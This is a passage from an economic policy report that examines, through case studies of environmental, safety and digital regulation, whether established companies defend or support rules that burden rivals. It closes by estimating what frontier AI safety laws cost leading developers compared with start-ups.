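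Small makers organised, and the regulator postponed much of the testing. In 2011 Congress exempted companies with annual sales of $1 million or less from some of the outside tests, for products they make in runs of 7,500 or fewer. Recalls of toys over lead fell in the years after the Act, so parents probably gained. The evidence on Mattel's motive is circumstantial. The company needed to win back parents' trust, so it would have wanted a federal testing rule even if every competitor could have complied just as cheaply.

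### Reading share prices: the cotton dust dispute

If documents are missing, share prices might show whether investors expected a rule to help the companies it covered. Economists tried this with a federal limit on textile workers' exposure to cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set the limit in 1978. The industry's trade association fought it up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981 (*Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Environmental Law Reporter).

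Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, nevertheless argued that the standard raised textile companies' profits. They thought it might cut the industry's output and raise prices, as a cartel would. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, explained the mechanism in general terms. In a competitive market, price follows the cost of the last and most expensive units produced, while a company's profit depends on its average cost. A rule that makes the least efficient plants much more expensive to run but barely affects the others can raise the price by more than it raises average cost. A company may therefore profit from the rule even if it owns some of the inefficient plants and no rival bears a heavier burden.

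Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, re-examined the question and disagreed. Both teams ran event studies, which compare a share's return with the return that the market's movement would predict:

- expected return = a + b × market return
- abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The researcher usually estimates a and b from a period before the event. If the abnormal return is positive and nothing else important happened to the company, investors presumably expected the event to raise its profits.

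*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) compared the two designs, then used company accounts instead of share prices.

| Study | Data | Window | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloney and McCormick | Monthly share returns, 14 textile firms | The 12 months of 1980, the year the standard took effect | Positive abnormal returns for both cotton and man-made fibre firms |
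| Hughes and colleagues | Daily share returns | 17 events in the development of the standard | No single event significant; taken together, a best estimate of a 23% fall in cotton firms' value; no advantage for larger firms |
| Feroz and colleagues | Company accounts | 1974 to 1991 | Surviving firms more efficient after 1981, and large firms more than small ones |

The choice of window probably explains much of the disagreement. A year-long window captures news that reaches investors slowly, but it also captures everything else that happened to textile companies that year. Suppose the unexplained part of a group's returns typically varies by 4% a month. Over twelve months it would vary by about 14%, which is enough to hide a real gain of 10% or create the appearance of one.

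Daily returns remove most of that noise, but investors had been able to follow the standard for years, so they partly expected each announcement. If they already thought the Supreme Court was 80% likely to uphold the standard, the ruling would have moved prices by only a fifth of the standard's full effect. That may be why Hughes and colleagues found no effect in any single event and had to combine them. Their 23% figure is also rough, since the range they consider plausible runs from an insignificant loss to OSHA's original estimate of the cost.

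In the lecture notes *Event Studies*, Maloney (2000) concedes that the share-price evidence was "relatively weak" and that results from long windows may be little more than amusing. Maloney relies more on the finding that abnormal returns were higher for companies that processed more cotton. This strengthens the evidence, although anything else that favoured cotton processors in 1980 would have produced the same pattern.

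The efficiency study is also inconclusive. Companies that survive a shake-out tend to look efficient whatever caused it, and textile makers were also facing a surge of imports. The surviving textile mills averaged 0.032 on the study's efficiency index after 1981, but about 0.015 without the final year, 1991. Small firms did leave the textile category faster than large ones, falling from 81 to 46 while large firms fell from 21 to 16. In clothing, the numbers of large and small firms both fell by nearly half.

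Hughes and colleagues make the stronger case, because they tied returns to dated events and their result fits the industry's decision to go to court. Event studies can miss real effects, though. McAfee and Williams (1988), in *Can Event Studies Detect Anticompetitive Mergers?*, applied the standard method to a merger already known to have been anticompetitive and found no sign of it in share prices. The 1982 paper alone would suggest that the industry profited from the cotton dust rule, but that is now an open question at best.

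### Whom the inspectors visit

A rule can also favour some companies if officials enforce it more strictly against others. *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1987, distinguishes this advantage from the one that arises when an equally enforced rule costs some companies more per unit of output. In the 1970s OSHA inspected small, non-union and southern or western firms more intensively, relative to their workforces, than large, unionised and northern ones. The bias against small firms had almost gone by 1978, while the regional bias had grown. Environmental law was similarly uneven, setting tighter standards for new plants than for old ones, and for plants in clean regions than for those in polluted ones.

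Bartel and Thomas then compared wages and profits across American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They concluded that large, unionised northern firms were gaining at the expense of small, non-union southern ones. Their evidence for this is stronger for wages than for profits. In industries with average unionisation and northern employment, more regulation was associated with lower profits at every plant size they report, including the largest. Profits rose with regulation only where unionisation or northern employment was well above average. They distrust their profit data, but suggest that workers may have captured most of the gain. If so, workers and their unions may have had more reason than shareholders to defend the rules.

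The study measures who gained from the bias but can't show that they lobbied for it. Its findings are still a reason not to judge a rule's effect on competition from the text alone. Two AI developers with identical duties could face very different costs if a regulator examined one company's safety framework line by line and accepted the other's on trust.

### What the cases share, and which ones are missing

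Most of these companies came to support the rules late. DuPont changed its position when domestic limits looked likely, Philip Morris after years of lawsuits, the toy makers within weeks of the recalls, and the large meat packers during a scandal. By then, having no rule was no longer an option, and each company was comparing the proposed bill with what Congress, the courts or a regulator might otherwise do. Their support is therefore as consistent with trying to prevent something worse as with trying to raise rivals' costs.

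Companies that backed safety rules also obtained terms that suited them. The meatpackers got free inspection, and Mattel could test in its own laboratories. The tobacco law ruled out a ban on cigarettes. When countries agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, they rejected compulsory licensing, which would have let DuPont's smaller competitors make the substitutes. The changes a company asks for are therefore better evidence of its motive than its endorsement is. Mattel's general support for testing didn't affect its competitive position the way its exception did.

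These histories are a poor guide to how often companies back rules to burden their rivals. Scholars are more likely to write about a company that asks for regulation, because that is surprising, than about one that fights a rule that would cost it money. The same firms have often fought rules. DuPont spent the 1970s resisting limits on CFCs, and *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to oppose a Massachusetts rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients. Most of the well-known cases also involve rules that passed, which leaves out companies that backed a burdensome rule and failed to get it.

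Salop and colleagues noted in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence that companies' pursuit of profit alone explained any such law. They proposed ruling out raising rivals' costs as a motive when a rule could not plausibly increase a company's profits that way. But a plausible gain doesn't prove the motive, because a rule can benefit consumers as well as some producers. To learn how common the behaviour is, a researcher would have to record the position of every company affected by a set of proposed rules, as Kennard did for the 2009 carbon bill. The cases collected here show that established companies sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals, but not how likely any particular AI developer is to do so.

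## Have companies that already complied defended rules against repeal?

Companies in several industries have defended rules they had already paid to meet, including some they once fought in court. American power companies defended limits on mercury, and large oil and gas producers defended limits on methane. But in 2025 most car makers backed the repeal of California's emissions rules, even though they had spent billions on the electric vehicles those rules required. Whether a company defended a rule seems to have depended less on how much it had spent than on what it stood to lose or save from repeal.

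### Power companies and the mercury standards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012, limiting mercury, acid gases and toxic metals from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Utilities, coal producers and Republican-led states sued. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered costs, but it left the standards in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Mercury and Air Toxics Regulations* (2020) explains. By April 2016 nearly every plant had either installed controls or closed.

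When the Trump administration began to reconsider the legal basis for the standards, the industry asked the EPA to leave the standards in place and to finish a legally required review of the remaining health risks. The Edison Electric Institute (2018), which represents investor-owned utilities, made the request in a July 2018 letter with the associations of public and cooperative utilities, two coalitions of generating companies and two trade unions. They also asked for a small saving through less frequent testing of units that run less often.

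The letter put the industry's spending at more than $18 billion, but this is the industry's own estimate, and the letter doesn't show how it was calculated. The letter describes the sum as capital investment, not counting operating costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Utilities say they're against EPA rollback on mercury emissions* (2020) treats it as everything the industry spent between 2012 and 2018, or about $3 billion a year. Either way, it is well below the $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion a year that the Obama administration had forecast. Some of the equipment was also used to comply with other rules. American Electric Power's share, over $1 billion, included the cost of meeting limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

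According to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018), American Electric Power and Duke Energy wanted the rule kept, arguing that they couldn't recoup what they had spent. Money already spent is normally no reason to keep a rule, but many utilities can charge customers only what a state commission allows, and they recover the price of a pollution control over many years. The Clean Energy Group (2019) and nine other organisations warned in a follow-up letter that rescinding the standards could jeopardise the recovery of these costs. In *EPA Gives Utilities A Headache With Mercury Rule Revision* (Goldberg, 2020), a lawyer for generators that supported the standards said that a utility may arguably lose the right to charge customers for an investment if no law requires it.

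Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on controls and recovers the money in equal parts over 20 years. After five years its customers still owe it $750 million. If repeal gives consumer groups even a one in ten chance of stopping the remaining payments, the expected loss is $75 million. The retention condition then needs another term. With G as the yearly gain from weaker competition, r as the recurring cost and D as the yearly value of whatever else depends on the rule, a company should want to keep the rule if

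G + D > r.

For a regulated utility, r may also be small, because customers usually pay the running costs of the controls as well. Such a company could defend the standards even if G were zero. For most of these companies G probably was close to zero, since every competing coal plant had complied too.

The risk to D had shrunk by the time the EPA acted. An analysis reported by S&P Global (2020) found that state commissions had already decided 33 of the 39 rate cases the industry had cited. The Edison Electric Institute replied that companies were still collecting the money. Law professor Richard Revesz told Reilly (2018, *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*) that it was also reasonable to ask whether the utilities wanted the health review finished under a friendly administration. A review that found no need for tighter limits would make it harder for the next president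 to impose them.

Some generators did have a competitive reason to defend the standards. Exelon, then the largest operator of nuclear plants in the country, told the EPA that the change was unnecessary and warned that coal plants might switch off their controls to save money. That would have made their electricity cheaper to produce, and Exelon sold into the same markets. Three companies that generate power from low-emission sources sued over the EPA's decision. When the coal producer Westmoreland asked the court to strike down the standards themselves, the same three moved to defend them. These companies fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than any others in the dispute, but they had spent little on mercury controls.

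The EPA withdrew the legal basis anyway in April 2020. Its administrator, Andrew Wheeler, called the utilities' worries "exaggerated". The emission limits stayed, but the utilities deserve little credit for that, because the agency believed a 2008 court ruling prevented it from lifting them. The EPA also completed the health review and concluded that tighter limits were unnecessary. The Biden administration restored the legal basis in February 2023, and the Edison Electric Institute (EEI) publicly thanked it.

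### The same companies and a stricter standard

In 2024 the EPA tightened the standards. It cut the limit for fine particles, which carry toxic metals, by two thirds, required continuous monitoring equipment, and held plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, to the same mercury limit as other coal plants. The industry reversed its position. Two signatories of the 2018 letter opposed the change. The American Public Power Association objected to the proposal in 2023, and the cooperatives' association asked the Supreme Court to suspend the final rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2024) shows that the Court refused.

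The three main associations behind the 2018 letter all filed comments supporting the second Trump administration's proposal to undo the tightening. *Utilities and fossil fuel industry support proposed Trump administration air pollution rollbacks* (Kim, 2025), written for a watchdog group critical of utilities, documents their support. American Electric Power, whose director of air quality had wanted to "let sleeping dogs lie" in 2020, also filed comments in support. The EPA repealed the 2024 changes in February 2026. The 2012 standards remain in force, and EPA (2026) describes them as "highly effective, and robust".

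Companies therefore defended the original standard and opposed the stricter one. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026), an analysis for Harvard's environmental law programme, notes that the EPA found 93% of the industry already met the stricter particle limit. If being ahead of rivals were enough to make companies support a rule, those companies should have welcomed one that put new costs on the remaining 7%.

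The companies probably had several reasons for not defending the rule. They would have had to buy and run monitors, and a plant that comfortably meets a limit has less margin for a temporary rise in emissions once the limit falls. Trade associations also speak for the members slowest to comply. Above all, utilities had so far spent little on complying with the new rule, so they had few costs to recover from customers. President Trump had exempted most plants until July 2029. Yet the EPA expects the repeal to save only $670 million from 2028 to 2037, less than 4% of what the industry says it spent on the original standards.

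The Edison Electric Institute took a similar position on carbon dioxide in 2025. According to *Industry shows tension over EPA plan to kill climate rule* (Chemnick, 2025), the EPA preferred to stop regulating power plants' emissions altogether, but the institute asked for a modest rule that would survive in court and give investors certainty. Kim adds that utilities can fend off some federal lawsuits over climate damage as long as the EPA has authority over these emissions. A weak rule would give them that protection while requiring little of them.

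### Large and small oil producers

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. In 2016 the EPA required oil and gas companies to limit methane leaks from new and modified sites. In August 2020 it removed the direct limits on methane, exempted low-production wells from leak monitoring and halved the number of checks at gas compressor stations. *Trump's methane rule rollback fractures oil industry* (Anchondo, 2020) reports that ExxonMobil, BP and Equinor had publicly supported federal limits. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, said its members couldn't absorb monitoring costs as large companies could.

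The small producers had a point, because checking a well for leaks costs about the same however much it produces. If a year's checks cost $1,000 per well, they add 27 cents to each barrel from a well producing 10 barrels a day, but only about a quarter of a cent if the well produces 1,000. Axios' *The many divisions over Trump's methane rollback* (2020) suggested that the rule might give the largest producers a competitive edge.

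That edge was probably worth little, because the world market sets the price of oil, so Shell would hardly have noticed if some small American wells had closed. The saving from repeal was also tiny. The Ohio public broadcaster WOUB reported an official estimate of up to $19 million a year for the whole industry. With both G and r close to zero, other considerations could easily decide Shell's position.

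The majors' reasons for defending the methane rules were their customers and the reputation of gas. Gretchen Watkins, the president of Shell's American business, explained them in a letter and a newspaper article in April 2021, both included in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Diverse Support for S.J. Res. 14 and Federal Methane Regulations* (2021). Watkins directly linked the rollback to France's decision, weeks later, to block a $7 billion purchase of American liquefied gas. Captured methane is also a product that Shell can sell. And gas companies cannot present their fuel as a cleaner alternative to coal if it leaks, even from a competitor's well. Watkins urged "any reluctant industry peers" to join in, which suggests that Shell wanted competitors to comply rather than fail.

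Congress restored the 2016 rule in June 2021 by passing a resolution that cancelled the rollback. The committee's list of supporters includes Shell, BP, Occidental, Devon, Pioneer and the gas producer EQT. It also includes ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest trade association, but their quoted statements endorse federal methane regulation in general and don't mention the resolution. Democrats controlled both chambers and supplied most of the votes, so the resolution might well have passed without the companies' support. That support made it harder for opponents to call the rule unworkable.

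Since then the government has added requirements, and the companies' support has weakened. In 2022 Congress created a fee on excess methane emissions, and in 2024 the EPA extended its standards to existing wells. The *Methane Bulletin* from InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, found trade associations united against the fee, which is almost entirely a recurring cost, but divided over the standards. In early 2025 Congress cancelled the rule implementing the fee, and it then postponed the fee itself until 2034.

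The 2024 standards have survived so far, in a weakened form. The EPA has delayed compliance dates, and environmental groups challenged the delay in court in December 2025. In February the law firm Bracewell (2026) relayed a report that the agency would keep the standards but change deadlines and other requirements as the industry had asked. On 27 October the EPA was due to announce plans to loosen the standards further, according to Scripps News' *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026). Industrial Info Resources' *EPA Proposal Seeks to Ease Rule Lowering Methane Emissions* reports that the draft focuses on wells producing 15 barrels a day or less, which make up almost 80% of American wells.

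Fieldnotes' *'And Not Much More'*, a watchdog investigation from September 2026, accuses the companies of bad faith, saying they are helping the administration to keep up a pretence of regulation while removing the effective parts. Fieldnotes investigates the oil industry and argues the case against it, but the companies' conduct elsewhere is consistent with the accusation. Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Chemical Sectors Urge EU to Ease Imminent Emission Rules* (2026) reports that in April 2026 ExxonMobil and BP joined a coalition asking the European Union to consider pausing its own, tougher methane rules. A company that mainly wants to tell customers and courts that the government regulates its methane can be satisfied with a fairly weak rule.

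### A rule that only required reporting

The closest parallel to a duty to report on AI models is the federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires large polluters to calculate and publish their emissions every year but not to cut them. In 2025 the EPA proposed ending most of the program. Bloomberg Government's *Big Oil Urges Trump to Rethink Plan to End Emissions Reporting* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that the change could save oil and gas companies up to $256 million a year.

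Many companies that report their emissions to the EPA asked it not to cut the reporting programme. A National Security Archive (2026) account lists ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the critics of the cut. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground rely on the programme's data to claim valuable tax credits. Gas exporters expect buyers in Europe and Asia to ask about emissions, and an official record is more convincing than a company's own figures. The EPA itself saw little value in the programme. Insurance Journal's *Why Big Oil Is Asking EPA Not to Cut its Polluter Reporting* (2025) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that it had "no material impact" on health or the environment.

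Oil and gas groups also supported only the version of the programme they were used to. They had sued over stricter methane reporting requirements that took effect in January 2025. None of the reasons they gave for keeping the programme depended on competitors finding it harder to comply.

### Car makers change sides

California may set its own vehicle emissions standards if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may copy them. In 2019 the Trump administration moved to weaken the national standards and revoke California's authority over greenhouse gases. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California to keep cutting their fleets' emissions, at a somewhat slower pace than the Obama administration had required. The deal exposed them to an antitrust investigation, which the Justice Department later dropped. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration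 in court.

General Motors left the lawsuit in November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidency. In January 2022 it recognised California's authority, which made it eligible again to sell cars to the state government. In 2025 it urged its employees to lobby senators to take that authority away. Vormedal and Meckling expect tactical supporters to follow the political climate in both directions, as GM did.

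The rule had also changed. The 2025 version required 35% of the new cars a manufacturer supplied in California to be electric or otherwise able to run without emissions in model year 2026, rising to 100% in 2035. Sales were well short of that in most of the states that had adopted the rule. A manufacturer that fell short would have had to buy credits from a competitor, usually Tesla, or send fewer petrol cars to those states. General Motors had committed $35 billion to electric and self-driving vehicles, and the rule would have protected part of that investment. But most established manufacturers were losing money on electric cars, and the requirement grew every year. In the retention condition, r was large and rising, and Tesla was the rival that gained most.

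The main trade association, whose members include the four companies that had sided with California in 2019, supported repealing California's waivers. Congress passed resolutions cancelling them, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day. But Tesla, which earned about $2.8 billion from selling credits in 2024, asked the EPA later in 2025 to keep a related rule, the federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. The agency abolished those limits in February 2026.

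### Refrigerants

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, or AIM Act, of December 2020 cuts their supply by 85% by 2036. Chemical companies and air conditioner makers lobbied for it. They included Chemours, a DuPont spinoff that took over DuPont's refrigerant business and sells patented replacements for HFCs. A single national schedule also spared manufacturers from a growing set of state rules, and quotas limited cheap imports.

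The EPA then set dates after which new equipment could no longer use the most harmful HFCs. Manufacturers redesigned their products, retooled their factories and trained installers. In September 2025 the agency proposed to relax some of these limits, mainly for supermarkets and cold stores, and to let installers install remaining stocks of older home air conditioners. Supermarkets, which would have had to buy the new equipment, welcomed the extra time. The equipment makers' trade association objected that the proposal would raise prices, because it would sustain demand for the old refrigerants while the AIM Act kept cutting their supply.

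Of these industries, refrigerants come closest to fitting the conjecture. Manufacturers had already paid to redesign their products and were selling them, so keeping the limits would cost them little, while relaxing the limits would help competitors with old stock or old designs. But the rule also created customers for a product that companies such as Chemours sold, an incentive that was missing from the mercury dispute.

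### Europe reopens its digital rules

European companies have had to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, since May 2018. Many hired data protection officers, mapped their data and rewrote their contracts. In 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting companies with fewer than 750 employees from most of the law's record-keeping. That November it also proposed narrowing what counts as personal data and making it easier to train AI models on such data. Large companies and their associations mostly welcomed the changes or asked for more, even though a large company that has already paid to comply should most dislike relief that only smaller firms get. Privacy campaigners led the opposition.

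The EU AI Act drew a similar response. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in its main duties. Mistral joined this request even though it agreed that same month to sign the Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay would not cover the core duties for the most capable models.

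These companies had less to protect than the power companies did. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so no company could have finished preparing for them, and few had a head start to lose. The GDPR is harder to explain this way, since companies had been complying with it for seven years. But much of the cost of a privacy law recurs, because staff must answer requests, assess new products and report breaches for as long as the law lasts. The proposals would also have let large companies use data in profitable ways that the law had made difficult.

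### Which conditions predicted a defence

| Rule | Already spent | Cost of continuing | Had rivals complied? | Who led or lagged, and what they sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury standards of 2012 | Over $18 billion, by the industry's estimate | Moderate, much of it charged to customers | Yes, or they had closed plants | Nearly all utilities had complied and wanted the standards kept; coal producers wanted repeal | Legal basis withdrawn in 2020, restored in 2023; limits still in force |
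| Mercury tightening of 2024 | Little | At least $78 million a year | 93% met the particle limit | Leaders and laggards both backed repeal through their associations | Repealed in February 2026 |
| Methane rule of 2016 | Modest | Up to $19 million a year for the industry | Small producers struggled | Majors led and defended it; small producers lagged and opposed it | Rolled back in 2020, restored in 2021 |
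| Methane fee and 2024 standards | Partial | High for heavy emitters | Many had not | Associations fought the fee and sought weaker standards | Fee postponed to 2034; standards being loosened |
| Greenhouse gas reporting | Systems in place for over a decade | Up to $256 million a year for oil and gas | Yes | Large companies had complied and wanted the basic programme kept | EPA proposed in 2025 to end most of it |
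| California vehicle rules | Tens of billions on electric vehicles | High and rising every year | Tesla far ahead | Most established makers lagged and backed repeal | Waivers cancelled in June 2025 |
| HFC limits | Products redesigned, factories retooled | Low for manufacturers | Partly | Manufacturers led and objected to relaxation | Relaxation proposed in 2025; AIM Act phase-down continues |
| EU privacy law and AI Act | High for privacy, partial for AI | High for privacy, uncertain for AI | Unevenly | Prepared and unprepared companies both sought relief | Changes and delays proposed in 2025 |

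The cost of continuing to comply is a better predictor of whether a company will defend a rule than the amount it has already spent, which is a poor guide. Companies rarely defended a rule when repeal would have saved them a lot. Car makers are the clearest example, as they had spent more than anyone and still wanted the rule repealed, while the oil majors defended a methane rule that had cost them little.

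A low recurring cost wasn't enough to make companies defend a rule either, as the 2024 mercury rule shows. In every clear case of defence, the companies also stood to lose something else if the rule was repealed, whether permission to charge customers for old investments, access to export markets, tax credits, or sales of a replacement product. Frontier AI developers have no state commission that lets them bill customers for past compliance, so the power companies' strongest motive doesn't apply to them, but the value of an official record to cautious customers might.

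Harm to rivals played a smaller part than the conjecture suggests. This motive fits the low-emission generators, Tesla and the refrigerant makers, and perhaps the oil majors to a small degree, but not most of the utilities, whose competitors had all complied. When a regulator proposed a stricter rule, even companies that already met it usually opposed it. These patterns come from only eight cases, chosen because they are well documented, so they are not statistical findings. It is also easy to find a special motive for each defence in hindsight.

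### Did defending the rules make a difference?

In these cases, companies that defended a rule never stopped an administration that was determined to act. The EPA withdrew the basis of the mercury standards over the objections of almost the whole power industry, and it rolled back the methane rule over those of Shell, BP and ExxonMobil. Both were restored only after an election. Most of the car industry supported Congress when it cancelled California's waivers in 2025, so that case doesn't show what a united defence would have achieved.

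Companies had more influence over what was left of a rule. The 2012 mercury limits are still in force, and the EPA has so far chosen to rewrite its methane standards rather than try to abolish them. In both cases the surviving version is close to what the large companies asked for, so they helped preserve the rule but also keep it weak. Some other repeals may never have been proposed because the industry had made clear it didn't want them. Those would be the most successful defences, but they can't be counted because they leave no record.

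A company's support for a rule can have a lasting effect if it helps to produce a law. The 2021 resolution on methane, which Shell and BP endorsed, cancelled a rollback. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, argues that it also gives the agency the legal authority to regulate methane from oil and gas sites. The agency could therefore keep regulating methane in 2026 while it dismantled most of its other climate rules, regardless of what Shell and BP wanted by then.

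## Do frontier AI rules cost rivals more than they cost the leading developers?

Whether the rules cost rivals more depends on the rival. Most start-ups are exempt from the American laws, so those laws cost the leading developers more than they cost most newcomers. A company that has just passed the legal thresholds spends a much larger share of its revenue on compliance than a leader does, and a large competitor with a small safety team has more to build. But the published estimates of compliance costs are tiny compared with the price of training a frontier model, and costs that low are unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

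### What compliance probably costs

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with these laws. The official estimates for California's SB 53 cover the state's own costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) puts the state justice department's costs at about $2 million a year, for eight positions and outside consultants.

The most detailed estimate of developers' own costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposed draft of the Act, which the think tank considered the most demanding version under negotiation. The calculation assumes five extra staff at San Francisco salaries. They work for three months on a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing. The estimate also includes the cost of an outside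 evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

| Operations used in training | Total investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. Most of the cost is fixed, so critics expect such rules to favour the biggest companies. The investment figures include buying the chips, so the percentages would be higher for a developer that rents its computers. The Future Society also wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and its draft text didn't contain the incident reporting that the final Act requires.

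A critic of regulation reached a similar total by a much cruder method. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read an early, stricter version of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest answers come to $843,000 in the first year and $480,000 in each later year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, although AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns that conventional compliance estimates are very unreliable too.

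Some estimates put the percentage much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could take up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Those figures are for individual AI applications, which may be quite cheap to build, so they can't be applied to a model that costs hundreds of millions.

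None of these estimates covers everything the current laws require of a developer. They leave out most of the work of monitoring internal systems for incidents, and nobody knows what an Illinois audit will cost in 2028. This section therefore uses a deliberately high illustrative figure of $20 million a year for what the laws add, enough to pay about 40 specialists $500,000 each. A leading company's whole safety operation might cost more, but most of it would exist without the laws.

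| Yearly revenue | $20 million a year | $1.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 4% | 0.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.003% |

At either price, the share of revenue lost is a hundred times as large for the company at the threshold as for the company with $50 billion. The sum is very small relative to the leaders' resources. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. That commitment is 40,000 times the illustrative $20 million.

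A compliance cost of 4% of revenue is a real burden, but competing at the frontier takes far more money. Training one model at the American threshold costs about €2 billion, by The Future Society's figures. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that high training costs and low running costs already push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, though they expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. If they are right, compliance adds a little to a barrier that is already very high.

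### Which duties reach which rivals

| Rival | State laws | EU regime |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up below the thresholds | None below 10²⁶ operations; a short report and incident reporting above it | No systemic-risk duties below 10²⁵, unless the AI Office designates the model |
| Company about to cross the revenue threshold | Framework, risk summaries and fees once it crosses; yearly audit in Illinois | Full systemic-risk duties above 10²⁵, whatever its revenue |
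| Large rival with a small safety team | Same as the leaders | Same as the leaders |
| Open-weight developer | Same as a closed developer of its size | Lighter documentation duties, until the model carries systemic risk |

Start-ups that build products on other companies' models have no obligations under New York's act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, licenses or hosts another company's model is not a frontier developer. A company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model probably isn't one either, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

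A start-up that trains its own model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns $500 million or less has a few light duties. It must publish details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and an ordinary model card is enough for this. It must also report critical safety incidents, but the fines in both the New York and California acts apply only to large developers.

### How the exemption reverses the argument

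The exemption spares newcomers the costs of complying with the safety rules, which answers the usual complaint that only large companies can afford such rules. A leading developer that mainly feared start-ups would therefore want the legislature to repeal the law or remove the exemption.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that frontier safety rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and small developers. This is some evidence that OpenAI is not trying to burden start-ups, although it may also have judged that no legislature would pass a bill without the exemption.

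A start-up loses the exemption if it grows large enough. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois will give it 90 days from first qualifying to hire an auditor. Passing the threshold would cost the illustrative company $20 million a year. If it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $40 million in annual sales to cover that cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $540 million in about six weeks.

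Investors might account for the cost before a company crosses the threshold. Suppose they expect a start-up to begin paying $20 million a year in four years' time, and they discount future costs at 15% a year. The payments would be worth about $88 million today, less than 2% of the value of a start-up priced at $5 billion. That could slightly lower the price at which the company raises money, but it seems very unlikely to determine whether anyone funds it.

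More companies will meet the computing test each year because the threshold is fixed while computing gets cheaper. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use, so the true numbers were probably higher. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will still spare the smaller developers of these models.

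In Europe these duties apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations owes the same kinds of testing and reporting as Google. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a developer has to estimate its computing before a large training run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The developer may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The premise that rules weigh more on small competitors therefore fits European law better than American law, even if The Future Society estimates the cost of compliance for such a model at only about €1 million.

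### When customers want the same documents

A start-up exempt from the rules may still have to do the paperwork to win large customers. A bank that receives a safety framework and test results from Anthropic could ask every other supplier for the same. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a market in which customers buy an AI system only if it meets a minimum standard of auditability. The seller provides exactly that minimum, but can still do less to prevent harm than would be best for society, because customers who can't easily switch have little reason to monitor what they bought.

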